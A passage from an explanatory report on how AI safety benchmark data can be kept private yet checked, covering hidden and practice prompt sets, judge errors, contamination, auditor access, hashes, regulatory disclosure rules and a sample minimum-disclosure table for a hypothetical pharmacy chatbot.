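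Outsiders can inspect the practice prompts for unclear wording, near-duplicates and gaps. They also learn something about the hidden prompts, because MLCommons collected more than twice as many prompts as it needed and split them into the two sets. But this shared source also makes the hidden test easier to prepare for. In Spiesberger and colleagues' experiment, training on variants of one half of a test raised scores on the other half. A developer who trains heavily on the practice prompts could therefore improve its official grade without making its chatbot equally safe elsewhere.

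The terms of use further limit outside scrutiny. A November 2025 version of MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibits anyone from publishing unofficial results. This stops developers from presenting a flattering practice score as an official grade. It also means a researcher who ran the practice prompts on five chatbots and found a serious weakness could not publish the scores.

Official grades also depend on a judge that outsiders can't fully inspect. A chatbot earns the top grade only if it gives harmful replies to fewer than 0.1% of the 12,000 prompts, which means fewer than 12. If the judge wrongly flagged one in every thousand safe replies, a chatbot that gave no harmful replies would be marked as failing about 12 prompts and could miss the top grade.

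Any hidden test also becomes less reliable if developers can take it repeatedly. Suppose 20 versions of a chatbot all have a true failure rate of 5%, and the developer tests each one on 400 hidden prompts. By luck alone, the best version will have a measured failure rate of about 3%. The organisation that runs the test should therefore limit the number of attempts and publish how many each developer made.

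Testing a chatbot through its developer's servers is also risky because it sends the hidden prompts to the developer. The testing organisation can forbid the developer to keep them, or it can ask for a copy of the model. NIST, the US standards institute, is taking the second approach in a testing programme scheduled to begin in summer 2026. Developers submit their models, and NIST tests them on data it keeps out of training sets. The first phase accepts only a very limited number of models.

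When a test is hidden, vetted auditors can check far more than the public can. They can relabel examples, look for near-duplicates, measure the judge's errors and read the harmful replies. But the public learns only what the auditor is free to publish. An auditor the pharmacy chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, and the pharmacy could show the auditor a better dataset than the one that produced the advertised score.

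A hash can rule out that substitution. Before the test, the pharmacy publishes the hash of the complete dataset file. The auditor later checks that the file it receives has the same hash. The pharmacy has to publish only one hash, with a date. Otherwise it could prepare several datasets and reveal the most flattering one.

Some developers may also have access to a private test that others can't see. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI helped fund FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of the problems. Readers who compare OpenAI's score with a competitor's need to know that OpenAI could see part of the test, although this doesn't show that OpenAI trained on those problems.

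The pharmacy could also publish its dataset when it stops using it. Outsiders could then check old scores in full, and the pharmacy would lose little by giving up a saturated set. But a customer who chose the chatbot in January gains little from learning two years later that a fifth of the labels were wrong. Because the pharmacy could postpone retirement indefinitely, it should announce a release date when it first reports a score. If next year's examples closely resemble the retired ones, publishing the old set also partly contaminates the new one.

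Regularly replacing test requests limits the damage from leaks. The pharmacy could write 500 new requests every six months and publish the previous 500. Suppose its chatbot passes 98% of the published requests and 90% of the new ones. The eight-point drop is well above the margin of error of about three points, but it could mean either contamination or harder new requests. Testing an older model whose training ended before the pharmacy published anything can show which. If that model also drops by eight points, the new requests are harder. If it scores the same on both sets, contamination is more likely.

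Renewing public tests can become constant work. OpenAI reports that leading models' pass rate on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, the test it recommended to replace SWE-bench Verified, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of that rise surely reflects better models. OpenAI has since audited SWE-Bench Pro for flaws as well.

Finally, a dataset builder can publish statistics about each example without publishing the example, such as its estimated difficulty or the share of models that failed it. These statistics show whether a few models could have passed by luck, whether most examples are too easy, and whether two models fail on the same ones, but not whether a hard example is mislabeled.

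In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that models had solved 165 of the 290 private FrontierMath problems (57%) at least once. It estimated that repeated attempts would not raise this above 70%. Allowing for errors in 10% of the problems, it concluded that about 20% were probably too hard for the models of the time. Seven months later, Epoch's review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Faulty problems alone could therefore account for the entire 30% that models seemed unable to solve, and nobody could have learned this from the statistics.

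The pharmacy needs more than one arrangement. It could publish most of its ordinary requests with a marker string, since forums already contain many similar ones, and hide a smaller set of unusual requests that it renews regularly. An auditor with full access could then check the hidden set and the most dangerous replies.

### What developers disclose and what rules require

Disclosure has improved in some respects since mid-2024, when most leading model releases that reported safety scores relied on undisclosed data. OpenAI now explains how it chose the examples in its Production Benchmarks, and Anthropic gives margins of error for its conversation tests and the number of requests behind some of its results. These details make the scores easier to interpret, but they don't let readers relabel the examples themselves.

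Formal duties require only a little more. The European Union has had a voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice since July 2025. Signatories that develop the most capable models agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The office can ask for more. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and to state how involved outside evaluators were.

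Neither obliges a developer to publish its test examples. Both also concern the most serious dangers, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, so they mostly don't cover the data behind an ordinary refusal score. Five samples show what a test looks like, but they are a poor check on its quality. If 10% of the labels were wrong, five random examples would all have correct labels 59% of the time.

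### A minimum disclosure for private sets

A developer with good reasons to keep its examples private can still publish enough for outsiders to judge what the score is worth. For the pharmacy's 1,000 requests, a minimum disclosure might look like this, with invented results:

| Subject | What the pharmacy publishes |
|---|---|
| Rules | The full policy, the scoring rule and the instructions to the judge |
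| Judge | It catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones |
| Coverage | Number of requests by clause, label, context and severity, with 870 left after removal of near-duplicates |
| Selection | 600 random customer messages from January to June, and 400 that staff wrote without looking at any model's failures |
| Labels | Outside experts relabelled 200 random requests without seeing the old labels and found eight errors |
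| Comparison | Scores for a word list and for a named open model, on the same requests |
| Access | Who has seen the requests, whether any supplier has, and how many versions of the chatbot took the test |
| Identity | The hash of the dataset file, the date of the test and the planned release date |
| Sample | 50 random requests with their labels, which an auditor draws and the pharmacy then replaces |

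The open model is useful because anyone can run it on other tests. If it scores 97% on the pharmacy's test and 70% on a public test of similar requests under the same scoring rule, the pharmacy's test is probably easy. The pharmacy should use a fixed version of the model so that the comparison remains valid after the developer releases a new one.

Readers can use the figures for label errors to make a rough correction. Eight errors in 200 labels is 4%, with a margin of error of about 2.7 points, so between 1% and 7% of all the labels are probably wrong. A reader who knows this won't attach meaning to a one-point difference between two chatbots' scores.

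An outside auditor has to confirm these statements, because the pharmacy could invent them as easily as the score. The auditor should also draw the 50 requests, since the pharmacy would be tempted to choose its best ones. If 4% of the labels are wrong, a random sample of 50 will contain at least one wrong label 87% of the time. If a request contains dangerous detail, the auditor can publish a description of it and note that it withheld the text.
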